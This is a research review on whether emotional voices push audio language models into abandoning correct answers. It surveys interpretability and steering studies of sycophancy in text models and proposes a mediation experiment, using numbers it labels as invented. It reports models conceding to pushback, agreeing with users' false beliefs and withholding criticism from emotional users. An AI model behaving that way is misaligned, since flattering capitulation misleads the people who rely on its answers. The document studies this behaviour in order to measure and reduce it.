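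This seems to contradict VoxAffect, where frustrated wording made no detectable difference. Emotional intensity could explain part of the gap. Dokme and colleagues found that the drop grew from 2.8 to 17.5 points as they trained the rewriting model to match the target emotion more strongly, even among rewrites that kept the mathematics intact. They also used six emotions, while the VoxAffect rewrites expressed only impatience and were not allowed to add insults or new facts. A loss of 2 or 3 points, at the low end of the *TEMPER* range, would also be hard to detect with VoxAffect's 353 tasks.

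Emotional text placed before an unchanged question has much less effect. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) tested prefixes expressing six emotions on three models and six benchmarks. Most combinations of model and task showed little change from a neutral prompt, and the larger effects were inconsistent in direction. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) added emotional sentences to questions from one of Anthropic's sycophancy tests. Encouraging sentences written by people raised accuracy by about 2.2 per cent and angry ones lowered it by 0.1 per cent, a drop too small to show that models sacrifice accuracy to please an angry user.

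Vocal emotion is present throughout the question, as it is in a rewrite, but it leaves the wording unchanged, as a prefix does. If the losses in *TEMPER* come from unusual phrasing that makes a problem harder to work through, an angry voice shouldn't cause similar losses.

### Sadness, loneliness and the pull of sympathy

A user's sadness may reduce accuracy more than anger does. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five text models to reply more warmly and compared them with the originals on factual, medical and conspiracy-related questions. On plain questions, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher. The difference grew to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, but anger did not significantly change it.

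The 11.9-point difference in errors with sad users is the gap between the warm models and the originals, so it doesn't show that sadness makes an ordinary model that much worse. Extra training alone doesn't explain the gap, because three of the models did about as well as the originals, or better, after the same kind of training with cold, direct replies. The warm models also agreed more often with users who stated a wrong belief along with the question. Their error rate was 11 points higher than the originals' in these cases, and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion.

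Ibrahim and colleagues used only written messages, but their results suggest that the effect of an emotional voice could depend on how a developer has trained the model to treat people. A voice assistant trained to sound caring might respond in the same way to audible sadness, although nobody seems to have tested this.

Emotion also affects how models judge the user's own behaviour. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven text models 200 Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. Each model judged the narrator as a third party, then replied to the same post as if the user had written it. When replying to the user, the models left out 27.7 to 46.3 per cent of the criticisms they had made of the narrator.

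A system prompt that described the user's recent mood raised the rate further. The average increase was 12.9 points for loneliness, 10.3 for distress and 7.8 for joy. The other moods, including anger, fell between distress and joy. Even joy produced more than half the increase that loneliness did, so much of the effect may come from having any personal information about the user in the prompt. A control with an unemotional detail, such as the user's recent move to a new flat, would help separate the effect of mood from that of personal information.

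Anger had a more striking effect in a second set of posts, where users stated unpopular opinions. Among opinions that GPT-4o had rejected as an independent judge, anger raised the share on which it took no position by 63.2 percentage points, but there were only about 38 such posts. In these replies, GPT-4o avoided disagreeing with an emotional person, which isn't a concession but is a plausible first step towards one.

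### Emotional pressure over several turns

Emotion plays a smaller role in text experiments where the user actually pushes back. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), a user asks eight models a question and then pushes a particular answer for three turns. If the question has a known answer, the user pushes a wrong one. In one condition the user simply repeats the claim, while in others an emotional or fallacious remark comes before the same words.

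The models adopted the user's answer in 15.0 per cent of conversations when the user simply repeated it, and in 13.2 per cent when the user added emotional pressure. When compared on the same models and questions, emotional pressure lowered adoption by 3.2 points (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 4.6). Fallacious arguments lowered it by 3.6 points. Because such different additions had nearly the same effect, the reduction probably has little to do with emotion. Any extra sentence may distract from the claim or make the user sound less certain.

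The emotional conditions were joy, despair, a shift from joy to despair, and a shift from anxiety to relief. None involved anger. The shifts could change answers a lot when a question had no correct answer. When a joyful user proposed a personal choice, Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed it in 85 per cent of conversations, but in only 30 per cent once the user's mood had turned to despair. Despair made the model less agreeable here, perhaps because it suggested that the choice was a bad one.

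Yang and colleagues found that models gave in on well-established facts in only 1.3 per cent of conversations, even after three pushes. Most of the cases behind the pooled rates of 15.0 and 13.2 per cent involved difficult puzzles or questions about opinions and personal decisions. A current model would therefore very rarely change its answer from Canberra to Sydney in a written conversation, whatever emotion the user expressed.

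As of December 2026, a limited search found no direct test of Premise 3, that an emotional voice makes a model concede more often. No experiment it found combined vocal emotion with pushback over several turns, such as an angry spoken "are you sure?" SYAUDIO comes closest, but Yao and colleagues varied the speed of the spoken challenge, not its emotion. VoxAffect varies the speaker's emotion but doesn't challenge the model's answers.

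The missing experiment would present both the challenge and a neutral remark in calm and angry voices, and test in a separate run whether the model detected the anger in the same clips. One challenge would probably capture most of the effect, since 84 per cent of the final adoptions in Yang and colleagues' experiment first appeared after the first challenge. The voices should range from mild irritation to obvious anger, because the models in VoxAffect missed mild irritation but mostly detected obvious anger.

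The choice of questions would matter as much as the choice of voices. If a calm challenge made a model abandon a correct answer 1.3 per cent of the time and an angry one doubled that rate, an experiment with separate conversations for each voice would need about 1,800 per voice to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Any effect of anger could be detected with far fewer conversations by using harder questions, which the model answers correctly but is more likely to change its answer to when challenged.

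## How language models come to abandon a correct answer

Nearly everything known about how a model abandons a correct answer comes from studies of text models, which don't take speech as input. The results are still relevant to the Canberra conversation because an audio language model chooses its words with the same kind of layers, often copied from a text model.

Suppose a model answers Canberra, then switches to Sydney when the user objects. The correct answer might be lost, so that the model no longer computes it in any form. It might be overridden, with Sydney's score rising above Canberra's without Canberra's changing. Or it might be suppressed, with some part of the model pushing Canberra's score down. Overriding and suppression can have the same effect on the log-odds. If Canberra starts at 6 and Sydney at 3, raising Sydney to 8 changes the log-odds by the same amount as lowering Canberra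 to 1. An edit could restore the correct answer if the model still represents it, but not if it is lost.

### A late shift towards the user's answer

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven text models multiple-choice questions, each with a user's remark such as "I believe the right answer is B". The option the user named was always wrong, and on average the models chose it 63.7 per cent of the time. This is not a concession rate, because the models had given no earlier answer and would sometimes have chosen that option without the remark.

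Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens at the answer position to find where the preference changes. They rescaled the four options' scores at each layer so that the lowest was 0 and the highest 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, neither the correct answer nor the user's was clearly ahead in the first ten layers. Their scores separated at around layers 16 to 19, where the correct answer pulled ahead if the remark was absent and the user's answer pulled ahead if it was present. In Qwen2.5 7B, the shift came at about layer 22 of 28.

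"Overridden" is slightly misleading here, since the correct answer never established a lead. If the user's option becomes the new maximum, rescaling also lowers the correct answer's score even when its raw score hasn't changed, so these curves don't show whether the correct answer was overridden or suppressed.

Wang and colleagues then patched hidden states in both directions. Copying the state from the run without an opinion into the run with one lowered Llama's agreement with the user by 36 per cent, though it is unclear whether this means percentage points or a relative drop. The reverse patch raised agreement to 47 per cent.

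The baselines suggest that the changes are measured in percentage points. When users described themselves as beginners or experts before giving an opinion, Llama agreed with them 46 to 49 per cent of the time, so the reverse patch only brought agreement to about the level that a stated opinion produces by itself. A fall of 36 points from there would leave about 11 per cent, which is how often a model that gets two thirds of the questions right would pick a particular one of the three wrong options if its errors were evenly spread.

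One would expect these numbers from simply swapping the two runs' answers, and the patch nearly did that. Wang and colleagues applied it at layer 32 of 32 in Llama and layer 27 of 28 in Qwen, where a patch mostly transfers a finished answer. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about where the opinion takes effect, and the evidence for a shift around layers 16 to 19 remains correlational.

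They also found that a user's claimed expertise changed any model's agreement rate by at most 4.4 points. They attribute this to the models not encoding expertise, citing a plot in which the hidden states for beginners and experts overlap along their main directions of variation. But such a plot can easily miss a smaller difference that a linear probe would find, so the models may have represented expertise without using it, as some audio models do with tone.

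### How a stated opinion redirects the answer

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* uses a better control to separate the effect of an opinion from the choice of an answer. The control prompt contains no opinion but swaps the letters of two options. If helium moves from option D to option B, the model should change its reply from D to B for reasons unrelated to deference. Patching into the control run shows where the model retrieves an answer, and patching into the run with the opinion also shows anything specific to the opinion.

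In Llama 3.1 8B, patching into the run with the opinion began to have an effect around layer 12, while patching into the control run had almost no effect before layer 17. The opinion therefore reaches the answer position several layers before the model selects an answer.

The researchers next patched individual attention heads, the separate attention operations that run side by side within a layer. Some heads after layer 16 mattered whether or not the user had stated an opinion, and seem to retrieve whichever answer the model will give. A few earlier ones, which the researchers call opinion heads, mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. The researchers kept only questions on which the opinion had turned a correct answer into the wrong one, so the share of answers that followed the user started at 100 per cent. Restoring four opinion heads to the output they gave when the user stated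 no opinion cut that share to 13.5 per cent. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the opinion was spread over more heads.

Opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's option more than the answer itself. When the researchers copied a head's output into an unrelated question, an opinion head raised the probability of the first question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as a retrieval head did. A pointer would have little effect there because the new prompt doesn't contain the option it refers to.

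On this account, the model looks up the wrong option, but the correct answer is neither lost nor suppressed, and the model looks it up again once the pointer is gone. Eight of the ten strongest opinion heads were also among the ten strongest when the user proposed a wrong answer in a second turn, after the model had answered correctly. The account therefore seems to cover cases where the model abandons a correct answer it has already given.

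Part of this mechanism exists before instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In Llama 3.1 8B, seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same before and after tuning. But tuning more than doubled the effect of the ten early heads that were strongest afterward, while the retrieval heads hardly changed.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* presents further evidence that models retain their knowledge when they agree with a false statement. In each of twelve open models, the same small set of heads signalled that a statement was wrong, both when the model judged it in isolation and when a user pressed the model to agree. Switching these heads off in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 per cent but barely changed factual accuracy, which went from 69 to 70 per cent. These heads therefore reduce agreement, whereas opinion heads increase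 it. The two findings are compatible, since a model could register that Sydney is wrong and still follow a pointer to it.

### Doubt without an alternative

The challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" names no other city, so an opinion head has nothing to point to. *Tracing mechanisms* tested this challenge and found that only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as when the user named an answer. Across all early heads, the correlation between these two kinds of challenge was 0.27, compared with 0.73 between naming an answer in the second turn and naming one in the original question.

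Some heads helped to preserve the correct answer when the user named a wrong one, but made the model more likely to abandon it when the user only expressed doubt. Linear probes showed that several of these heads strongly encoded the correct answer after the challenge, and the paper concludes that they suppress it.

The claim that these heads suppress the correct answer is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. A head that encodes the correct answer could instead be promoting it, and the argument for suppression depends on a patching result that compares two quite different positions in the conversation. The restored output comes from just before the model first answered, so it may bring back a general readiness to give that answer. Directly measuring how much each head lowers the correct answer's score would settle this. The result also comes mostly from Llama, because Gemma changed its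 answer in response to bare doubt so rarely that only 12 examples were usable.

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of challenge in Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, with free-form answers. They trained linear probes to distinguish conversations in which the model abandoned a correct answer from those in which it kept it. In Gemma, a probe of the whole hidden state reached 99.6 per cent accuracy at layer 15, and a probe of the feed-forward blocks reached 97.3 per cent. Among attention heads, only a few in the middle layers gave high accuracy.

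They then used the probes' weight vectors as directions to steer the models away from conceding. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B (%) | Llama 3.2 3B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Selected attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1 | 42.7 |
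| Feed-forward blocks | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Whole hidden state | 41.2 | 44.2 |

High probe accuracy thus poorly predicted where steering would work. Steering several feed-forward layers at once sometimes produced gibberish. Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering attention heads works better because attention carries the user's doubt to the reply. The 32 heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's objection and the model's own apology, while the 32 with the least accurate spread their attention over the whole conversation.

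The evidence is much stronger for Llama than for Gemma. The published percentages fit a test set of about 164 questions. If that is the size, Gemma abandoned 35 of 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Llama abandoned 44 of 85 without steering and 21 of 84 with it. Llama also corrected about as many wrong answers with steering (roughly 18) as without it (roughly 20), so steering didn't simply make it keep its first answer regardless. On two other sets of questions the improvement was smaller, between 1 and 8 points.

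Genadi and colleagues also steered Gemma along a direction that earlier work had linked to truthfulness. This made both its first and second answers more accurate but hardly changed how often it conceded. Accuracy and the tendency to concede seem to be partly separate, which again suggests that a model can concede without losing the correct answer.

### A search that found no direction

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a similar signal and mostly failed to find it. They asked Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B trivia questions and challenged every answer in four ways, including simple doubt, a claim of expertise and an emotional appeal ("That answer really upsets me"). The models replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 41.8 and 43.1 per cent of cases.

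Llama gave a new wrong answer more often after the emotional appeal (52.4 per cent) than after bare doubt (37.8 per cent), while Qwen did so less often (37.7 per cent against 49.7). Llama's gap shrinks from 14.6 to 7.3 points when the count includes cases where it withdrew its answer without giving another, which were more common after bare doubt. In the emotional appeal, the user also mentions having expected something else, so the two prompts differ in more than emotion.

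For the internal analysis, they saved the hidden state at the last token before the model's second reply. For each question, they subtracted the average state before replies that held firm from the average state before replies that gave way, then averaged these differences across questions. They scored the resulting direction by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random case of giving way above a random case of holding firm. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

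In a pilot with 52 conversations, the direction seemed to work, with an AUROC of 0.81. But each state had 1,536 numbers. With about 30 times as many numbers as examples, this method can separate almost any labelling of the examples used to build it, including a meaningless one. Aamir and Bin Adil therefore set up several safeguards:

- They tested each direction only on questions that had played no part in building it, since conversations about the same question are near-duplicates.
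- They repeated the analysis 20 times with shuffled labels.
- They ran the same procedure on a difference known to exist, between prompts with and without a challenge.
- They fixed a pass mark in advance, at an AUROC of at least 0.70 and clearly above the shuffled results.

The pilot's score fell from 0.81 to 0.53 on unseen questions. With the full data, the best layer in Qwen scored 0.582, slightly above the threshold of 0.574 from shuffled labels, and the best layer in Llama scored 0.548, below its threshold of 0.581. Both scores were well below 0.70. The known difference scored 1.000 in both models.

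This careful result is good reason to distrust directions that researchers have tested only on the data used to find them. However, the known difference was very easy to detect because the two kinds of prompt contain different text. A perfect score therefore shows that the procedure works, but not that it could find a subtle signal. The model may also settle on its answer only after the reply has begun, which a probe at that position would miss.

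### Whether the findings conflict

The sharpest apparent conflict is between the 99.6 per cent probe accuracy in Genadi and colleagues' study and the near-chance scores in Aamir and Bin Adil's. Model size and the kind of probe might explain some of the difference, but the position of the probe could matter more. Aamir and Bin Adil read the model's state before the reply began, while Genadi and colleagues don't state which token they used. If their probes read tokens from the reply, they could have been detecting a concession the model had already begun to write. The high accuracy even in early layers fits this explanation, because those layers already contain the words but have had little chance to compute a decision.

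Aamir and Bin Adil suggest that the signal may be in attention heads rather than in the hidden state as a whole. This can only be part of the answer, because a head's output is added to the hidden state, so a signal in a head should also be present there unless something cancels it. But it might be so faint that a difference of averages would miss it, while a trained classifier would pick it up. Running their protocol on single heads in Gemma 3 4B, just before the reply, would test this.

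These results are compatible with *Tracing mechanisms*, because a model could have a definite mechanism for conceding but no single capitulation direction. For example, a head that suppresses the model's first answer would suppress "Canberra" in one conversation and "Venus" in another. These effects point in different directions, so they would mostly cancel in an average over questions.

Successful steering in other studies doesn't settle the dispute either. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports less sycophancy in all 30 configurations tested, including a drop from 57.0 to 25.3 per cent in Qwen3 8B, but the result concerns deference to authority in a larger model. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a steering direction meant to reduce sycophancy overlapped equally with correct and incorrect agreement, although the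 model represented the two differently. Steering can therefore lower a sycophancy score by making the model agree less in general, even when agreement is correct.

Researchers also disagree about where in the model sycophancy arises. In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël traces it in ten of eleven open models to one weight matrix in a single feed-forward block. Compressing that matrix's dominant direction reduced sycophancy, and amplifying the direction increased it. Attention heads and feed-forward blocks could be successive steps in one process, since each receives the output of earlier ones. Nobody seems to have tested this by editing both in the same model.

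The studies suggest that naming a wrong answer misdirects the model's retrieval, while expressing doubt without naming one probably suppresses an answer the model has already given. They offer little support for the idea that the correct answer is lost, partly because of the questions they used. *Tracing mechanisms* kept only questions that the model still answered correctly after the options were reordered, which removes lucky guesses. When a model abandons a guess, there may be no stored answer to override or suppress.

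Most of these experiments also required a short or immediate answer. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when a model can't finish reasoning, giving in and correcting itself look like a single tendency to change its answer. The two become separate when it can finish. Attention heads identified in tests with one-letter answers may therefore have less influence when a model works through the question again before replying.

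### What may carry over to audio

Some audio language models are built on the text models in these studies, or on close relatives. Audio Flamingo 3 is built on Qwen2.5 7B, where Wang and colleagues saw the late shift towards the user's answer. LLaMA-Omni, a speech model, is built on Llama 3.1 8B, so the head-level results for Llama could be checked there. Many of the heads kept their role through instruction tuning, so they may well have kept it through audio training too, but this is a guess until someone tests it by patching them.

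Audio language models seem to process information in the same general order as text models, where information arrives first and the answer follows later. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to the audio positions of Qwen3-Omni while it processed recordings. To separate the effect of the sound from that of the written options, they kept the text identical and replaced the recording with another one or with silence. Content that depended on the sound began to appear about 12 per cent of the way through the network and was clearest in the middle layers. Patching the audio positions showed that the model had used this content before the last fifth of its layers.

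Models may begin to process speech and text differently in their late layers. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the same questions as speech and as text. On a set of reasoning problems, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 72.7 per cent correctly from text and 59.9 per cent from speech. Its hidden states for the two versions were similar in the middle layers, but the correct answer's lead over the other answers differed in the last six. On questions that the model got right only from text, the lead was larger with text, which is expected because Hsu and colleagues grouped the questions by which version the model got right. In Qwen2-Audio, the states for speech and text were not very similar even in the middle layers, so results from text models are less likely to transfer to it.

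A model would abandon a correct answer more easily if it favored that answer by a smaller margin. If Canberra is ahead by 3 in log-odds when the question is typed and by 1 when it is spoken, a challenge that lowers the log-odds by 2 changes only the answer to the spoken question. This could help explain, without a mechanism specific to voices, why models in SYAUDIO gave way more often when both the question and the challenge were spoken.

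Attention may also work differently for speech and text. At the position where Qwen2.5-Omni chooses its answer, attention in the last six layers was spread over a median of 3.7 times as many tokens for speech as for text. When "are you sure?" is typed, an attention head that responds to doubt can attend to a handful of tokens, but when it is spoken, the phrase is spread over about 25 vectors, each containing a small part of it.

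The only direct study of concession inside an audio model that a limited search turned up is a steering experiment by Yao and colleagues on Qwen2-Audio. For each question, they ran the model with and without the user's pressure and computed

d = h_without − h_with

from the hidden states at the last token. They then added a multiple of d to the state at every step of the reply, in late layers. On spoken arithmetic questions, the share of correct answers abandoned after "are you sure?" fell from 37.0 to 19.2 per cent, and on ethics questions it fell from 38.4 to 25.4 per cent.

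This shows that late hidden states can control whether the model keeps its answer, but it explains little about why the model abandons it. Yao and colleagues computed a separate direction for each question from a run in which nobody had challenged the model. That direction may mostly encode the original answer, so adding it would restore the answer regardless of why the model had changed it. They also tried multiplying the direction by factors from 8 to 40, and even a factor of 8 moves the hidden state far beyond the natural difference between the two runs.

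Their results for wrong first answers support this reading. In those cases, they reversed the direction to push the model away from its original answer. Outside the mimicry condition, the model then reached the correct answer 34 per cent of the time on average, about the rate expected if it always switched to one of the other three options at random.

Yao and colleagues did not examine individual attention heads, so it is unknown whether the heads that respond to a typed "are you sure?" also respond to a spoken one, or whether they respond more strongly when the speaker sounds angry.

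## Testing whether encoded emotion produces the concession

Audio language models encode the emotion in expressive speech, and language models sometimes give up correct answers under pressure. Premise 4 is that when an angry voice makes a model concede more often, it does so because the model encodes the anger. A limited search found no test of this in an audio model. One way to test it is causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular intermediate step.

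### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013, dating from 2001) illustrates the method with a drug that gives some patients a headache, for which they take aspirin that also affects the disease. The drug acts on the disease both directly and indirectly through the aspirin, which is the mediator. To isolate the direct effect, Pearl imagines giving everyone the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. To isolate the indirect effect, he imagines withholding the drug but giving each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it.

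In the Canberra conversation, the angry voice corresponds to the drug and the model's encoding of anger to the aspirin. Let Y(v, e) be the share of correct answers that the model abandons when the challenge comes in voice v and the encoding has the value that voice e would give it. With a for angry and c for calm, Pearl's definitions become

total effect = Y(a, a) − Y(c, c),

direct effect = Y(a, c) − Y(c, c),

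indirect effect = Y(c, a) − Y(c, c).

Pairing an angry recording with a calm encoding measures the direct effect, which includes every influence on the answer that bypasses the encoding, such as loudness. Pairing a calm recording with an angry encoding measures the indirect effect.

Doctors can't normally observe these mixed cases, because nobody can be both treated and untreated. Researchers can create them in a language model by running it twice and copying an internal state from one run to the other. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used this method to study gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The paper expressed the total effect as a proportional change, 13.1/0.14 −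 1, or about 93.

For the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set one neuron to the value it had with "man". They did the same for attention heads, using sentences that test who a pronoun refers to. In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them.

In a linear system, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. A language model isn't linear, so they may not. Suppose a model concedes more often only when a voice is loud and the model also encodes anger. An angry recording with a calm encoding then has no effect, and neither does a calm recording with an angry encoding. The direct and indirect effects are both zero, although the angry voice does cause concessions. Pearl gives a relationship that holds regardless:

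total effect = direct effect + [Y(a, a) − Y(a, c)].

The term in brackets is the drop in concessions when the model receives the angry recording but has the calm encoding. Premise 4 is about this drop, because it measures how many of the extra concessions would disappear if the encoding didn't register the anger. Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that the direct and indirect effects in GPT-2 roughly added up to the total.

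A total effect near zero doesn't rule out mediation either, because opposing effects can cancel out. In Pearl's example, a contraceptive pill may cause blood clots, but it also prevents pregnancy, and pregnancy makes clots more likely. Similarly, encoded anger could make a model concede more often while another feature of angry speech, perhaps clearer pronunciation, makes it concede less often.

### The experiment step by step

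The experiment needs an audio language model that researchers can run themselves and voices expressive enough for the model to detect their emotion. The mildly frustrated voices in VoxAffect are not expressive enough.

1. The researchers choose questions that the model reliably answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after a challenge. Capital cities are probably too easy for current models.
2. Several speakers record "are you sure?" in a calm voice and an angry one. Listeners confirm the emotion, and a separate test confirms that the model can tell the recordings apart.
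3. The model receives the question and its own correct answer, followed by one of the recordings. Everything before the challenge is identical in every run.
4. Using other sentences and other speakers, the researchers find the direction d (scaled to length 1) that separates angry from calm speech in the vectors that the projector passes to the language model.
5. They run the angry challenge again, but shift its audio vectors along d until their average position matches that of the calm recording.
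6. The model writes a full second answer, which the researchers score as kept, replaced with a wrong answer, or withdrawn.

If mₐ and m_c are the average values of h · d over the angry and calm clips, the shift in step 5 is

hᵢ ← hᵢ − (mₐ − m_c) d

for every audio position i. This avoids having to align the two recordings, because it uses only their averages. It also preserves changes in the emotion over the course of the clip.

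The experiment can distinguish anger from other possible causes of the concession, such as volume or a noisy microphone, only if it changes part of the audio representation and leaves the rest alone. Everything the language model receives about the voice passes through the audio vectors, so replacing all of them would turn the angry run into the calm run. The concession rate would then fall to the calm rate whichever of these was the cause.

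Shifting activations along one direction may also fail to remove the emotion, because other directions can carry it. The researchers should train a new probe on the later layers of the edited runs. If the probe can still distinguish these runs from calm ones by emotion on unseen speakers, the edit has only weakened the encoded anger, which could still cause any remaining concessions.

### A worked example

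The following numbers are invented. They show how often the model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

| Invented condition | Concession rate (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Calm challenge | 10 |
| Angry challenge | 18 |
| Angry challenge, emotion component removed | 13 |
| Angry challenge, random direction of equal size removed | 17 |

The total effect of the angry voice is 18 − 10 = 8 points. Removing the emotion component lowers the rate by 5 points, and the direct effect is the remaining 3. But removing a random direction also lowers the rate by 1 point, so part of the drop may come from disturbing the audio vectors in any way. That leaves 5 − 1 = 4 points specific to the emotion direction, or about half of the total effect.

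The 4 points could be an underestimate if the model also encodes anger in directions that the edit missed, or an overestimate if d captures something that merely accompanies anger, such as volume. The remaining 3 points can be attributed to a cause other than emotion only if the new probe can no longer detect the emotion.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 17 and 13 per cent, a test would need about 1,250 conversations per condition if each condition used different conversations. Applying both edits to the same conversations would require far fewer, for example about 400 if the two edits led to different outcomes in 8 per cent of them.

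Two additions would make the result easier to interpret. Researchers could include trials in which the first turn contains a wrong answer. If the edit prevents corrections as often as concessions, it has only made the model less likely to change its answers. They could also add the angry component to the calm recording. If this raised the concession rate from 10 to 14 per cent, encoded anger would be enough to cause concessions without the rest of the angry voice. If it had no effect, the encoding might still matter, but only in combination with something else in the recording.

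### Loudness, misheard words, length and speaker

Loudness is the most obvious alternative explanation, because some of the emotion features that Peng and Nuchged found varied with the energy of the sound. Setting all the recordings to the same volume, both when finding d and when testing the model, would mostly rule this out.

Arousal is harder to separate from anger because it is part of anger. Yet a recording can easily convey arousal without much anger, as the frustrated voices in VoxAffect show. Luo and colleagues used an emotion recogniser and found that the frustrated instruction reliably raised arousal and dominance, each by 0.71 standard deviations of the paired differences, but barely changed valence. These speakers may have sounded more energetic to a model without sounding displeased.

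Testing a delighted "are you sure?" with as much arousal as the angry one would help separate the effect of anger from that of arousal. If it produced as many extra concessions, and shifting along d removed those too, the mediator would probably be arousal rather than anger. That would still be interesting, since it would mean a speaker's emotional state affects factual answers, but it would be wrong to describe the model as giving in to anger.

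The model might also misinterpret the angry recording, perhaps taking "are you sure?" as "you're sure." Asking it to transcribe each recording catches many such errors, but the edit could introduce new errors or correct old ones. The model therefore needs to transcribe the edited versions too, and the analysis should be repeated using only conversations where all the transcripts agree. A transcript can miss a change from a question to a statement when the words stay the same, so the model should also be asked whether the speaker asked a question or made a statement.

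The edit doesn't change the number of audio vectors, so if a short clip causes concessions by supplying fewer vectors, it will still do so after the edit, and its effect will count as direct. Clip length could still distort the test if d encodes it, which may happen if the angry clips used to find d were mostly shorter than the calm ones. Researchers can prevent this by choosing clips so that the angry version is shorter in half the pairs and longer in the other half. Speaking rate should be balanced in the same way, because Yao and colleagues found some signs that models conceded slightly more often when the challenge was faster.

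The speaker's identity could be mixed up with emotion in a similar way, because an angry performance can sound like someone else even when the same person records both versions. Luo and colleagues checked for this with a speaker-recognition network, which represents each voice as a vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.94 between clips of the same task, 0.93 between different tasks in the same voice and 0.14 between different voices, so the frustrated instruction hardly changed who seemed to be speaking. That check used synthetic voices, and actors who shout may be less consistent. Finding d with one group of speakers and testing it with another reduces the risk that the direction reflects a particular person's voice.

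### Damage from the edit

An edit can lower the concession rate by damaging the model. If the model can no longer process the challenge, it may repeat its first answer, which would look like resistance to pressure. The worked example includes a random direction to check for this.

Research on steering text models provides some precedents. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares steering against sycophancy with steering along ten random vectors at the same strength, and reports the average and spread of the random vectors' effects. Using several vectors matters because a single random direction might happen to affect the answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes a similar control, with random directions almost perpendicular to the sycophancy direction, and also has a language model score each reply for coherence from 0 to 100. A separate check reverses the order of the answer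 options to distinguish a change in sycophancy from a general tendency to choose "Agree".

For a fair comparison, the random edit must move the hidden states as far as the emotion edit does. Deleting a state's component along a random direction would not do this. In Qwen2-Audio, each vector has 4,096 numbers, and its component along a random direction is typically about 1/√4,096 of its length, or 1.6 per cent. The component that separates angry from calm speech could be many times larger. Compared with such a small random edit, almost any emotion edit would seem to have an effect specific to emotion. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the factor (mₐ − m_c) in the shift formula and replacing d with a random direction of length 1.

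Even edits of equal length can have very different effects. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports steering experiments on nine small text models. At similar strengths, the effect on the measured activation of the target emotion ranged from 17 in one model to 7,591 in another. The paper attributes much of this range to anisotropy, the tendency of a model's hidden states to point in similar directions, rather than to how strongly the models represent emotion.

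Anisotropy could also make a random direction too weak a control. Natural hidden states vary a lot along some directions, probably including the emotion direction, and hardly at all along others. A stricter control would use a direction that separates two sets of real recordings by something irrelevant, such as the microphone. If removing that direction lowered concessions as much as removing the emotion direction, the effect would have little to do with emotion.

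### A patch that carries the answer

As in the emotion-label experiments, a late patch may only transfer an answer the model has already computed. A hidden state from the calm run could restore "Canberra" even if emotion did not cause the concession.

In audio models, as in text models, a patch may transfer the answer itself. *From Semantics to Readout* (2026) describes patching experiments on a version of Qwen2.5-Omni trained to find when a sound occurs. The two prompts in each of the 100 pairs used the same recording but asked about different events. Patching the last token before the answer had little useful effect in most of the 28 layers, but in the final layers it sharply improved recovery of the correct start time. A patch that works only in the final layers probably carries the answer, or something close to it.

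Patching the audio positions avoids this problem when the recording comes before the question, but in the Canberra conversation the spoken challenge, "are you sure?", comes after both the question and the model's first reply. In the language model's layers, the challenge's audio positions can attend to the word "Canberra" and store information about it. Patching those positions in a middle layer could therefore transfer information about the model's first answer along with the emotion.

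The edit in step 5 avoids this because it is made at the projector's output, where the vectors depend only on the recording and the language model has not yet combined the challenge with anything else. But an early edit changes everything the later layers compute from those vectors, so researchers can't tell from it where in the language model the emotion has its effect. To find out, they would need to follow the early edit with patches in later layers.

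*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* swaps the letters of two answer options as a control, which would also be useful for those later patches. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching late attention heads had very similar effects whether the opinion or the swapped letters had changed the answer (a correlation of 0.85). For earlier heads, the correlation was only 0.26. In an audio experiment, a component that mattered for angry challenges but not for swapped letters would be a better candidate for the mediator. The heads that respond to a typed "are you sure?" would be an obvious place to start looking.

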